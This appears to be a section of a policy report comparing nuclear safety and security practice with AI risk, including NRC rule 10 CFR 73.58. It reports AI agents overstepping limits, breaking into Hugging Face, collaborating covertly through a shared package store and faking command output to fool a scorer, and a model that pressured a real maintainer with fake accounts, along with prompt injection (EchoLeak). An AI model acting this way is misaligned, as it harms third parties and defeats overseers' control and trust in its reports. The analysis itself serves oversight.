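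If misuse is treated as diversion, a hazard analysis has to establish what authorised customers could do with the model and whether anyone would notice, as well as whether outsiders can be kept away from it. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) describes protracted theft, in which an insider repeatedly removes quantities too small for the measuring system to detect. Enough small thefts of less dangerous material can add up to the equivalent of a more dangerous category. The spies who broke their campaign into harmless-looking tasks did much the same, and misuse safeguards that assess each request separately are likely to miss this tactic.

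The comparison with nuclear material accounting fails because nothing goes missing when someone misuses an AI model. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with the accounts. A developer can log every request, but a request to check a network for weaknesses may come from the network's owner or from a thief. Inspectors also deal with fewer than 200 states, while a popular model has millions of users. Protecting the model's weights from theft is the part of AI security that most resembles guarding a nuclear store, because it means keeping out intruders.

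### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, giving commands to a computer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They infer what the agents "believed" or were "motivated by" from the agents' conduct, messages and recorded reasoning.

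OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. In each task, the agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI's instructions allowed no other route, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

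The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not submit it because they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and disqualify them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have submitted the flag and passed.

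The agents therefore worked hard to pass, by deception, a check that did not exist. Some agents coordinated the work of hundreds of others. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but would give the rest useful information. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents were able to run commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scoring worked and were much less interested in stealing answers. By 13 July many of the agents' runs had ended and Hugging Face had cut off their access.

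In their recorded reasoning, agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, although some may have done so only briefly. The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the evidence by faking the displayed results of commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were all small tests, and whenever agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the scoring program rather than people.

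Nothing suggests that a person wanted the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was going on. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. By the 2016 definition, the break-in was an accident, and a fairly typical case of reward hacking. Under the DeepMind scheme, it was misalignment, because the agents knew what they were doing was wrong. Ordinary human mistakes also contributed, including the impossible tasks and the shared store that let agents find one another.

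### Tests that reached real people

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm.

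Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the misuse safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models were off. As at OpenAI, the test conditions differed from ordinary use.

Classifying this case requires knowing whether the model believed its targets were real people. In August, AISI could not yet say when the agent had realised it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked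 in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

This was a mistake if the model sincerely believed the people were simulations, but misalignment if it produced the reasoning to justify what it was going to do anyway. The experiments point towards misalignment but aren't conclusive, because a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what guided its conduct during the task.

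Anthropic had by then examined four other incidents that look similar from outside. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests built by a partner company. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that believed what it was told would have had a much better reason than Mythos 5 to think its targets were not real, so these four cases are closer to accidents.

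They also show how easy such events are to miss. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed an incident from January, which the company identified in August while preparing transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, as Fortune reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it ended up as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police would receive the same false tip whether a model did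 not realise the form was live or knew and filled it in anyway.

### Models as insiders

In all these incidents the model started with some access that people had given it, as an insider at a nuclear plant does. The IAEA defines an insider as a person with authorised access who "could commit, or facilitate" criminal or intentional unauthorised acts. Insiders have at least one of three advantages over outsiders (access, authority and knowledge), and one may be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who seldom enters the plant could still issue a false delivery order.

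Insiders can choose the weakest target and the best moment. The IAEA warns that they may spread an act over a long period, tamper with equipment in preparation, falsify records, or set off an alarm to see how the guards respond. OpenAI's agents did several of these things, including falsifying records and setting up automatic messages to report back on how the scoring program behaved after an agent submitted its work. Shah and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that developers treat a model much like an untrusted insider, with access controls, logs and monitoring.

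Many of the IAEA's measures also apply to AI because they don't depend on why the insider acts. Under these measures, employees get only the access their work requires. The operator divides areas, duties, working hours and information so that one person is unlikely to have everything needed for a malicious act. It also keeps a record of who saw sensitive information and protects that record against changes. A licence applicant could describe equivalent measures for a model without a theory of the model's aims.

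Vetting is harder to apply to AI models. The IAEA wants operators to check people's identity, qualifications and trustworthiness before giving them access. Assessors may look at criminal and financial records, past jobs and colleagues' impressions for warning signs such as debts, drug dependence or a desire for revenge. A new model has no such history, but its developers can put it through thousands of invented situations and read its recorded reasoning, which no employer can do with a candidate. However, a model may treat those situations as invented, as Mythos 5 often did, which makes it hard to tell what it would do in a real one.

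Human insiders and AI agents also differ in motive. The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as insiders' motives, which suggest remedies such as good working conditions, help with personal problems and the threat of punishment. It expects a non-violent insider to give up when identification becomes likely. OpenAI's agents were pursuing a passing score, the aim OpenAI had given them, and some accepted failing their own task to help the others. The threat of dismissal or prosecution would do little to deter such an agent.

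The likeness is weakest where a model runs as many identical copies. Nuclear sites use a two-person rule, under which nobody does certain kinds of work alone. Suppose that one employee in 100 would help with a theft. If the operator picks two at random and their inclinations are independent, the chance that both would help is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that both are copies of one model, that the first would help in one situation in 100, and that when it does, the second goes along nine times out of ten:

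0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, or about 1 in 110

The second copy has added almost no protection. This is a common cause failure, because both copies share the same disposition. The figures are invented, but the participation rate of over 90 per cent at Hugging Face suggests the concern is realistic. Some of that agreement may have come from persuasion on the message board rather than a shared disposition, but a second reviewer that is easy to persuade is no better than one that shares the first's disposition.

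Copies of an AI model do not always agree. A version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. But one refusal among hundreds is a poor basis for a two-person rule that relies on copies to check each other.

The same difficulty affected the investigation. There was far too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies, but they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

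The IAEA also describes the unwitting insider, whom an adversary exploits without the insider knowing, for instance through a disguised link in an email. A model hijacked by text it reads fits this description well. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a firm's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden text meant for the assistant. When the employee later asked the assistant a question, that text could lead it to pass confidential data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

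EchoLeak involves a malicious sender, an innocent user and a model that cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions. Lin and colleagues class such hijacking as a security breach that can lead to a safety failure, which is reasonable when a person has planted the text. But the same weakness can cause harm without a malicious person. Agents on the message board received assignments from other agents, and Wijk and colleagues note that they may have taken these for instructions. An analyst who studied this weakness only as a route for attackers would miss the case in which one model misdirects another.

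### What a two-way division misfiles

The nuclear division asks whether a person meant to cause harm. Applied to the AI cases, it gives these results:

| Case | Did a person want the harm? | What the evidence suggests about the model | Nuclear division | Source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Yes | The operators deceived it about their purpose | Security | Misuse |
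| EchoLeak, 2025 (a flaw, with no known victims) | An attacker would | It could follow an outsider's text | Security | Misuse, through a hijacked model |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | No | It recognised the attack as wrong | Safety | Misalignment, helped by faults in the test |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5, 2026 | No | Unclear whether it took the targets for real people | Safety | Probably misalignment |
| Anthropic's four earlier incidents | No | The test told it that everything was simulated | Safety | Closer to accident |
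| Real websites, 2026 | No | It often worked around restrictions | Safety | Accident or misalignment, depending on the case |

The division between safety and security works for the espionage campaign, and for EchoLeak as long as an attacker is responsible for the text. It fails most clearly for the Hugging Face break-in, and probably also for the AISI case. If the break-in were classed as a safety matter, it would go to analysts whose methods allow them to neglect combinations of failures that would rarely coincide by chance. The agents searched for such combinations, as a saboteur would, and used a shared software store, exposed credentials and a weakness in another company's servers together.

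Treating the case as a security matter instead would cause different errors. A design basis threat depends on the state's intelligence about possible attackers, and no intelligence service was following a research prototype at OpenAI. Security staff looking for a culprit might also neglect the impossible tasks, an ordinary benchmark fault that gave the agents a reason to cheat.

A three-way division avoids both errors but needs more information, because someone has to decide whether the model knew what it was doing. This can be hard even with more than a thousand transcripts of agents' reasoning. At Hugging Face, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reviewer's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that it might be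 less worrying than it looked, because the other agents had approved it and, for all the agent knew, the code's owner might have too. Wijk and colleagues considered the conduct straightforwardly malicious.

METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would mainly ask which "motives" drove the misbehaviour, and how training and the conditions of use produced them. The answers would help developers choose a fix. If a model misunderstood its situation, the developer can describe it more clearly, but if the model understood and went ahead, the developer may have to change how it trains the model.

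Analysts write a hazard analysis before anything has happened, so they do not need to establish intent. The IAEA's definition of an insider covers anyone with access who *could* commit a malicious act, and operators protect against such people without first finding out who means harm. Similarly, an analyst can include a model that works around its limits without deciding whether Mythos 5 was sincere.

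The analysis still has to draw on past incidents, and it is more practical to classify them by conduct than by intent. The analyst can ask whether the source of harm tried another way when something stopped it. A saboteur does this, as did the agents at Hugging Face, but a failed pump does not. Investigators can usually tell from the transcripts, provided that nobody has altered them. This test would group some models that had honestly misunderstood their situation with misaligned ones. That is acceptable for designing defences, because a barrier has to hold against a model that keeps trying, whatever it believes about its situation.

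## When protection against one hazard weakens protection against another

Some protective measures at a nuclear plant reduce the risk of both accidents and attacks, while others reduce one risk but increase the other. Engineers can usually fix such a conflict once they know about it, for example by providing a spare key for a locked door. But they can easily miss it, because the people who install the door and the people who may need to get through it quickly work in different departments. US regulators therefore require plants to look for these conflicts before they change anything. AI developers face similar conflicts, but researchers have measured few of them.

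### Measures that serve both aims

The thick steel and concrete containment building around a reactor holds in radioactive material after an accident and shields the reactor from attackers. The IAEA report INSAG-24 gives several other examples. Controls on room access protect workers from radiation, keep unqualified people away from vital equipment, and keep out intruders and weapons. In an emergency, managers can use the entry records to check that everyone has left.

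Measures against human error often help against malicious insiders too. A control system that prevents two valves from being opened in a dangerous order stops both a tired technician and a disgruntled one. Passive safety systems work without pumps or commands, for instance by letting water run down from a high tank. They leave operators fewer chances to make mistakes and may give attackers less to tamper with.

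A measure designed for safety may be inadequate for security, and vice versa. A containment wall that withstands the pressure of escaping steam may not withstand explosives placed against the outside, so analysts have to check it for both. Using one measure for both purposes also makes the plant more dependent on it. If the safety and security analyses rely on the same door, a fault in that door weakens both kinds of protection, and anyone who removes it for repair needs to tell both departments.

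### Conflicts at nuclear plants

Barriers cause the most obvious conflicts. A barrier that delays attackers may also delay the fire brigade or block an evacuation route. Some plants are laid out to channel attackers into an area that guards can shoot across, but the same layout can make it harder for operators to reach their equipment, and shots might hit equipment that the reactor needs. According to INSAG-24, heavy bunkering can hinder routine maintenance, and during an attack guards may have to keep operators out of a room where someone needs to turn a valve.

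Safety work can also weaken security. An electrician who cuts the power to an area before repairing a cable may switch off the security cameras there. Many plants do much of their maintenance while the reactor is shut down for refuelling, so large numbers of outside contractors are on site when equipment is open or out of service.

The NRC's *Managing the Safety/Security Interface* (Regulatory Guide 5.74, 2015) lists ten kinds of activity that security staff should review. Some look harmless. A parked trailer can block a camera's view or lengthen the guards' route. A new chemical tank next to a fighting position could endanger the guards who use it. Fire procedures may send an operator across the guards' field of fire, so the operator might not be able to make a trip that the plant's safety analysis depends on.

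Even practising for an attack can put safety at risk. The guide tells plant operators to consider whether blank ammunition, laser equipment or radio transmissions in a mock attack could affect the plant, and whether the barriers that stop guards from bumping into safety equipment could themselves cause problems.

The operators' run through locked doors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1985 is a documented example of security conflicting with safety. But the investigators recorded no delay from the locks, so the case does not show how much such a conflict harms safety.

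Conflicts can also involve hazards other than accidents and attacks. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the NRC exempted the Quad Cities plant in Illinois from some of its fatigue rules, which limit working hours to keep staff alert. A plant may be unable to follow these rules if it has to run for weeks with only the staff already on site. The NRC allowed the plant to replace the limits with other controls on fatigue.

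INSAG expects safety and security specialists to resolve most conflicts by finding a specific solution together. If they can't, it advises choosing the option that minimises the overall risk to the public. This is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often attacks will happen to compare with the frequency of accidents.

INSAG wants police or soldiers who come to a plant's aid to consult the operator before they act on the site, since they may not know which equipment is keeping the reactor cool. There may be no time for this during an attack, so INSAG also recommends identifying in advance when they would have to act at once and writing procedures for those situations.

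### The American rule on changes

The NRC's rule on these conflicts grew out of its response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2002 and 2003 the agency ordered nuclear plants to strengthen their security, and by October 2004 it had approved revised security plans for all of them. According to the NRC (2009), the plants responded with measures such as more patrols, more barriers and stricter access control. Plants designed in the 1960s and 1970s had acquired many new obstacles in a short time.

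Meanwhile, the NRC had received a petition, PRM-50-80, asking for rules on plant changes that could weaken protection against sabotage. While reviewing the new security plans and watching mock attacks, the agency also came to think that plants needed to review the interface between safety and security. It proposed requiring this in October 2006, as part of the first major revision of its reactor security rules in nearly 30 years. The final rule took effect in May 2009, and existing plants had until the end of March 2010 to comply.

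The requirement is section 73.58 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 73.58. It goes further than the NRC's summary of the petition, because it covers security measures that harm safety as well as changes that harm security. NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009) gives the full text, which is only four paragraphs long. The first applies the section to every operating power reactor licensed under the NRC's two traditional licensing routes. The other three contain the duties:

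- The plant must "assess and manage the potential for adverse effects on safety and security" before it changes its equipment, its conditions or its security. This includes effects on the emergency plan.
- The review must cover both planned work and "emergent" work, which comes up unexpectedly. The section gives examples, including maintenance, new procedures, restrictions on access and changes to guards' duties.
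- If the plant finds a potential conflict, it must tell the appropriate staff and take compensating action, so that it still meets its safety and security obligations.

A separate section, 73.55(m), requires the plant to review every part of its security programme at least every 24 months, including an audit of how well it manages the interface between safety and security.

Regulatory Guide 5.74 describes one acceptable way to comply, but plants do not have to follow it. A plant can build on its existing procedures for reviewing modifications. Staff who know each subject help plan the work. The security department can review proposals from thirteen areas, including operations, fire protection, chemistry and training, and the plant needs a corresponding way to review security changes that could affect safety.

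To save time, reviewers can begin with 16 screening questions about a proposed change. If any answer is yes, the plant may need to compensate for the change. By a rough count, seven of the questions concern harm to security alone, such as whether the change would reduce the time attackers need, and only a few are mainly about harm to safety. This imbalance is probably deliberate, because plants had a long-established procedure for reviewing how modifications affect safety.

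That older procedure also has a gap, because it exempts maintenance and certain temporary modifications expected to last less than 90 days. Such work can still affect security. For example, a trailer parked for a week can block a camera. The NRC's guide makes clear that the plant must deal with these effects before the work starts, by one procedure or another.

### One change from proposal to audit

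Suppose intruders could reach a plant's backup pump room five minutes after setting off an alarm, but guards need six minutes to get there. The security department proposes a steel door with an electronic card reader, which would delay the intruders by three minutes.

Operations staff review the proposal because it affects a room they use. After a certain equipment failure, an operator has ten minutes to open a valve in that room, and getting there currently takes eight. With a working card reader, the door would add half a minute. But the same failure can cut power to the reader, and the operator would then have to wait for a guard with a key.

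One of the NRC's screening questions is whether a new password on a device used to shut down the plant could delay operators when time is critical. The card reader could cause the same delay, so the reviewers conclude that the plant has to compensate. They add a mechanical lock that works without power and keep its key in the control room.

| Arrangement | Intruders delayed for | Operator reaches valve, power on | Operator reaches valve, power off |
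|---|---|---|---|
| No new door | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Door with card reader | 8 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Door with card reader and key | 8 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| What the plant needs | More than 6 minutes | No more than 10 minutes | No more than 10 minutes |

The last of the three designs meets both needs, but it also requires review because an insider could copy or steal the key. The security department therefore asks for a sealed cabinet and a count at every shift change.

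Installing the door also creates temporary conflicts. The builders' scaffolding blocks a camera, and they have to remove part of the old wall. The plant posts a guard until they finish, and tells the guard and the builders to keep the operator's route clear. When auditors next review the interface between safety and security, they check that the key is in its cabinet and time an operator's walk to the valve. If the walk now takes eleven minutes because someone has put up a fence, the plant records the problem and corrects it.

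Now suppose that a mechanical lock was impossible and the reviewers had to choose by overall risk. The accident that needs the valve while the power is off happens once in 10,000 years, and without a key the operator arrives too late to prevent core damage. The door therefore adds 0.0001 cases of core damage per year. It also raises the chance that guards stop an attack on the pump room from 50 to 90 per cent. If *f* is the number of such attacks per year, the door prevents 0.4*f* cases of core damage per year. The benefit exceeds the cost when:

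0.4*f* > 0.0001, so *f* > 0.00025, or one attack in 4,000 years

Nobody knows whether attacks are more frequent than that. But if the plant can let the operator in on time in nine cases out of ten, the added accident risk falls to 0.00001 per year and the threshold falls to one attack in 40,000 years. A good compensating measure therefore makes the decision depend less on an attack frequency that nobody can estimate. This is a strong practical reason to look for such a measure before trying to weigh the risks.

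### The proposal to remove the rule

In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to delete section 73.58. The deletion is a very small part of a roughly 250-page revision of its security rules. President Trump had ordered the agency in May 2025 to revise its rules wholesale and, for reactor security, to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks".

The agency would delete the section because it considers that level of detail more suitable for guidance. A single requirement in section 73.55(l)(1) would replace it. The NRC describes this requirement as performance-based, meaning that it sets the result and the plant decides how to achieve it.

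| Duty | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and manage effects on safety and security before a change | Yes | Yes, in almost the same words |
| Consider a stated range of changes, including unplanned work | Yes | No stated range |
| Tell the appropriate staff about conflicts and compensate for them | Yes | Not in the new requirement |
| Audit how the plant manages the interface | At least every 24 months | Yes, but with no fixed interval |

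The central duty to manage conflicts would therefore survive, and a plant that ignored a conflict it had found would hardly be meeting it. Other paragraphs would still require plants to coordinate their security plans with their other plans and to compensate for broken security equipment. In an emergency, a licensed operator could still approve suspending a security measure if this was immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate alternative was apparent.

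But moving the details into guidance would make them voluntary. According to Regulatory Guide 5.74, NRC staff generally may not tell a plant that failing to follow such a guide is a violation. An inspector who found that nobody had told the guards about a maintenance job would have to argue that the plant had breached its general duty, without a specific requirement to cite. This would probably matter most for small or hurried jobs, since many people review large projects anyway.

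The NRC's case for deleting the details is also weaker because the same proposal would add very similar ones elsewhere. Licensees of certain sites that hold nuclear material of moderate strategic significance would have to tell the appropriate staff about conflicts among safety, security and material accounting, and compensate for those conflicts. It isn't obvious why these duties are too detailed for a power reactor if they are worth stating in a rule for those sites.

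Moving the requirement could also exempt some plants from it. Under the proposal, a licensee would analyse whether attackers within the design basis threat could cause a release above set limits. If they could not, even without guards or any action by operators, the plant would be exempt from the rest of section 73.55, apparently including the new interface requirement. Such a plant would rely on its design for security, and a later safety modification could give attackers a way to cause such a release that the original analysis had ruled out. The licensee would presumably have to keep the analysis up to date, but would no longer have a separate duty to look for conflicts between safety and security.

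### The new security objective

The proposal would also change the objective of reactor security. Plants must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel, but they would instead have to prevent any release of radioactive material that would cause doses above limits already in the NRC's licensing rules.

This would bring security closer to safety, because both would measure harm by the radiation dose to people. It would also give containment more weight. Under Varnado and Whitehead's method, sabotage succeeds once the core is damaged. Under the new objective, an operator might count an attack as defeated if the core melted but the containment building kept the dose below the limit.

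The NRC argues that the objective would suit new kinds of reactor, some of which have no conventional core, and would let designers consider safety and security together from the start. Plants that comply with the current rules could stay as they are or choose the new options, which include operating without the fixed minimum of ten armed responders and, if the Commission approved, relying entirely on police or other armed responders from outside the site.

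The agency would also replace "high assurance" in its security rules with "reasonable assurance", the term it uses for safety. Its commissioners decided in 2016 that the two terms meant the same thing in practice, and that security rules should not aim for zero risk. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a press release that the proposal would eliminate unnecessary burden "without compromising security" (NRC, 2026).

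The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a US advocacy group, disagreed strongly. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, argued that the rule was simply meant to save reactor owners money. UCS objected that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that severely damaged a plant and released more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It also warned that local police might be delayed by other duties and lack the training and resources to fight terrorists. It welcomed one part of the proposal, stronger protection against theft of certain fuels that could be useful for making weapons.

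The NRC's estimates support part of Lyman's point about money. The agency expects the whole proposal to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of the savings going to the industry. Savings alone do not show that protection would get worse. The objection to the new objective is more serious, because once an attack has melted the core, containment is the main remaining barrier, and the attackers may be able to damage it too.

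Neither UCS's statement nor the public meeting account in Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) mentions section 73.58. Its removal seems to have attracted much less attention than the changes to guards and dose limits.

The comment period ended on 27 July 2026, and the NRC seems not to have issued a final security rule by early December. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a rule on reusing government test data as the first major change to reactor regulations that the agency had completed under the president's order. The NRC has since announced other final rules, including one reported in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), but they concern its procedures. Section 73.58 therefore appears to remain in force.

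### Shared measures in AI

Several ordinary precautions protect against more than one source of harm from AI. Backups let a company restore customer records whether an agent deleted them by mistake, on a hostile user's instructions, or to pursue its own aims. Cutting a model off from the internet limits the damage from a mistaken command, makes it harder for a misaligned model to reach other systems, and hinders theft of its weights.

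These measures rely on keeping AI agents isolated, much as safety and security at a nuclear plant can both rely on the same door. When OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate through a shared software store, that gap affected every protection that relied on their isolation.

Developers also use measures that protect against one hazard but weaken protection against another. Some of these conflicts have appeared in real incidents, and a few have been quantified, but others are supported mainly by argument.

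### Testing with the protections off

Before releasing a model, developers and government institutes test whether it could help with serious crimes such as hacking. They often switch off the misuse safeguards for these tests, because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. They may also give the model internet access so it has the same tools as a real attacker. Both choices give testers better information about misuse, but they remove barriers that might have contained an accident or a misaligned model.

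The nuclear equivalent is maintenance that cuts the power to a security camera. The work has to be done, but someone should stand guard in the meantime. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without misuse safeguards, and the model took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of the runs. The conflict is documented, but measuring the effect of either choice would require comparing runs with and without each protection. Internet access clearly let the model reach real people. The misuse safeguards might not have stopped it, since they are designed mainly to block harmful requests from users.

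In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the most direct route to outside harm, but it may also make the tests more artificial. A model might then have better reason than Mythos 5 had to treat people as simulated, and developers would learn less from its behaviour about what it would do in real use.

The NRC's procedure for changes could apply to such a test with little alteration. Suppose a team wants to turn on internet access for a week. The people who measure hacking ability would explain why they need it, and the people responsible for containing the model would ask what the model could reach. They might agree to allow only a short list of websites and to have someone watch the runs live, with authority to stop them. Afterwards, an auditor would check that the team had closed the connection. The 90-day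 exception in the older nuclear procedure is a warning, because a team could easily treat a test of a few days as too temporary to review.

### Filters that also stop defenders

Defenders and attackers make many of the same requests, so a filter that blocks searches for flaws in a program reduces misuse but may also leave flaws unrepaired.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the side effects of filters that Anthropic had built mainly to block requests for help with weapons, such as chemical weapons. In automated tests, the filters reduced the success rate of attempts to get round the model's protections from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of ordinary traffic, but the filters increased the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent.

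The average increase in refusals is small, but a few people could be refused much more often. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 10,000 come from legitimate specialists in a sensitive field. An increase of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 more refusals. If they all fell on the specialists, the filter would block 38 per cent of their requests, and other users would notice no change. This is an extreme assumption, and the study did not concern hacking, but it shows why a developer should measure refusals among defenders separately.

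Developers can compensate by giving defenders special access. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, but gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 two months later, the model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so that a user with an innocent question could still get some help. Special access works best for large organisations that can easily prove who they are. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need access just as much but have more trouble getting it.

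### Removing dangerous material from training

Filters and account checks are of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, because users can run the model on their own computers without these safeguards. The developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous skills.

The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but the previous model had scored only 33 per cent. The new model would otherwise have gained 57.5 percentage points over its predecessor, and removing the material cancelled about a sixth of that gain:

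(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33) = 9.5 / 57.5 ≈ 0.17

The test shows a modest but measurable reduction in the model's ability to attack. It does not show how much defensive ability the model lost, and defenders may need some of the same skills as attackers to check for flaws. Moonshot could measure this conflict by testing both versions of the model on programs with known flaws and comparing how many flaws each version finds and repairs. If the safeguard reduced the model's ability to repair flaws much less than its ability to attack, it would be a good one for open models despite its limited effect.

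Results from biology are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. The models resisted extensive later training meant to restore the knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in a request.

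Knowledge of hacking may be harder to separate from useful knowledge than knowledge of biological weapons is. A programmer who understands how a program manages memory knows much of what is needed to attack it, and no developer would remove that knowledge from the training data of a model meant to write software. This could explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 81 per cent, although Moonshot may also have missed some of the material it wanted to remove.

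### Model security and outside evaluators

A developer can protect its model's weights by giving very few people and computers access to them, as Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND. But outside evaluators may need close access to find out whether the model is dangerous. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators who can only send requests and read the answers will miss problems. They can search for failures more efficiently if they have access to the model's internal workings, and they can find abilities that its safeguards were hiding if they can train it further.

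Giving outsiders access could plausibly lead to a theft, but without that access a dangerous ability could plausibly go undiscovered. The case for this conflict rests more on argument than on measurement, and nobody knows how likely either outcome is.

A simple calculation at least shows when the conflict is sharpest. Suppose that each person with access has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 per year of leaking the weights, by carelessness or on purpose, and that a developer admits ten evaluators:

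| Employees with access | Yearly chance of a leak without evaluators | With ten evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The evaluators add about one percentage point to the risk in both cases, which is a minor increase for the developer with 50 employees but triples the risk for the one with five. A company that is careless with its own access therefore has a poor excuse for turning evaluators away, while one with very tight security has more reason to hesitate.

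The evaluators may not need a copy of the weights, however. Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators could study the model on the developer's premises or through a controlled connection, without taking it away. The developer can then supervise them, much as staff at a nuclear plant escort visitors through a vital area. For some questions, records may be enough. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in learned a great deal from the agents' transcripts. These arrangements reduce the risk of theft but give the developer more control over what the evaluators see. A regulator that relied on the results would therefore need to know what access the evaluators had asked for and what they had received.

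## Secrecy, staff cultures and the choice of one regulator or two

Safety and security staff can resolve a conflict only if they can tell each other about it. This can be difficult at a nuclear plant because safety staff learn by sharing information, while security staff protect the plant partly by withholding it. The two groups often have different backgrounds, and in some countries they answer to different regulators. In the best-known example of the harm this can do, Japan's regulator received a set of US security measures years before the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, but they never reached the plant.

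### Why safety shares and security withholds

An accident at one plant is a warning to every plant with the same equipment. If a pump fails because of a faulty seal, operators elsewhere can replace their own seals, provided that someone tells them. INSAG-24, a report by the IAEA's safety advisers, therefore treats openness as the general rule in safety, and adds that it helps reassure the public.

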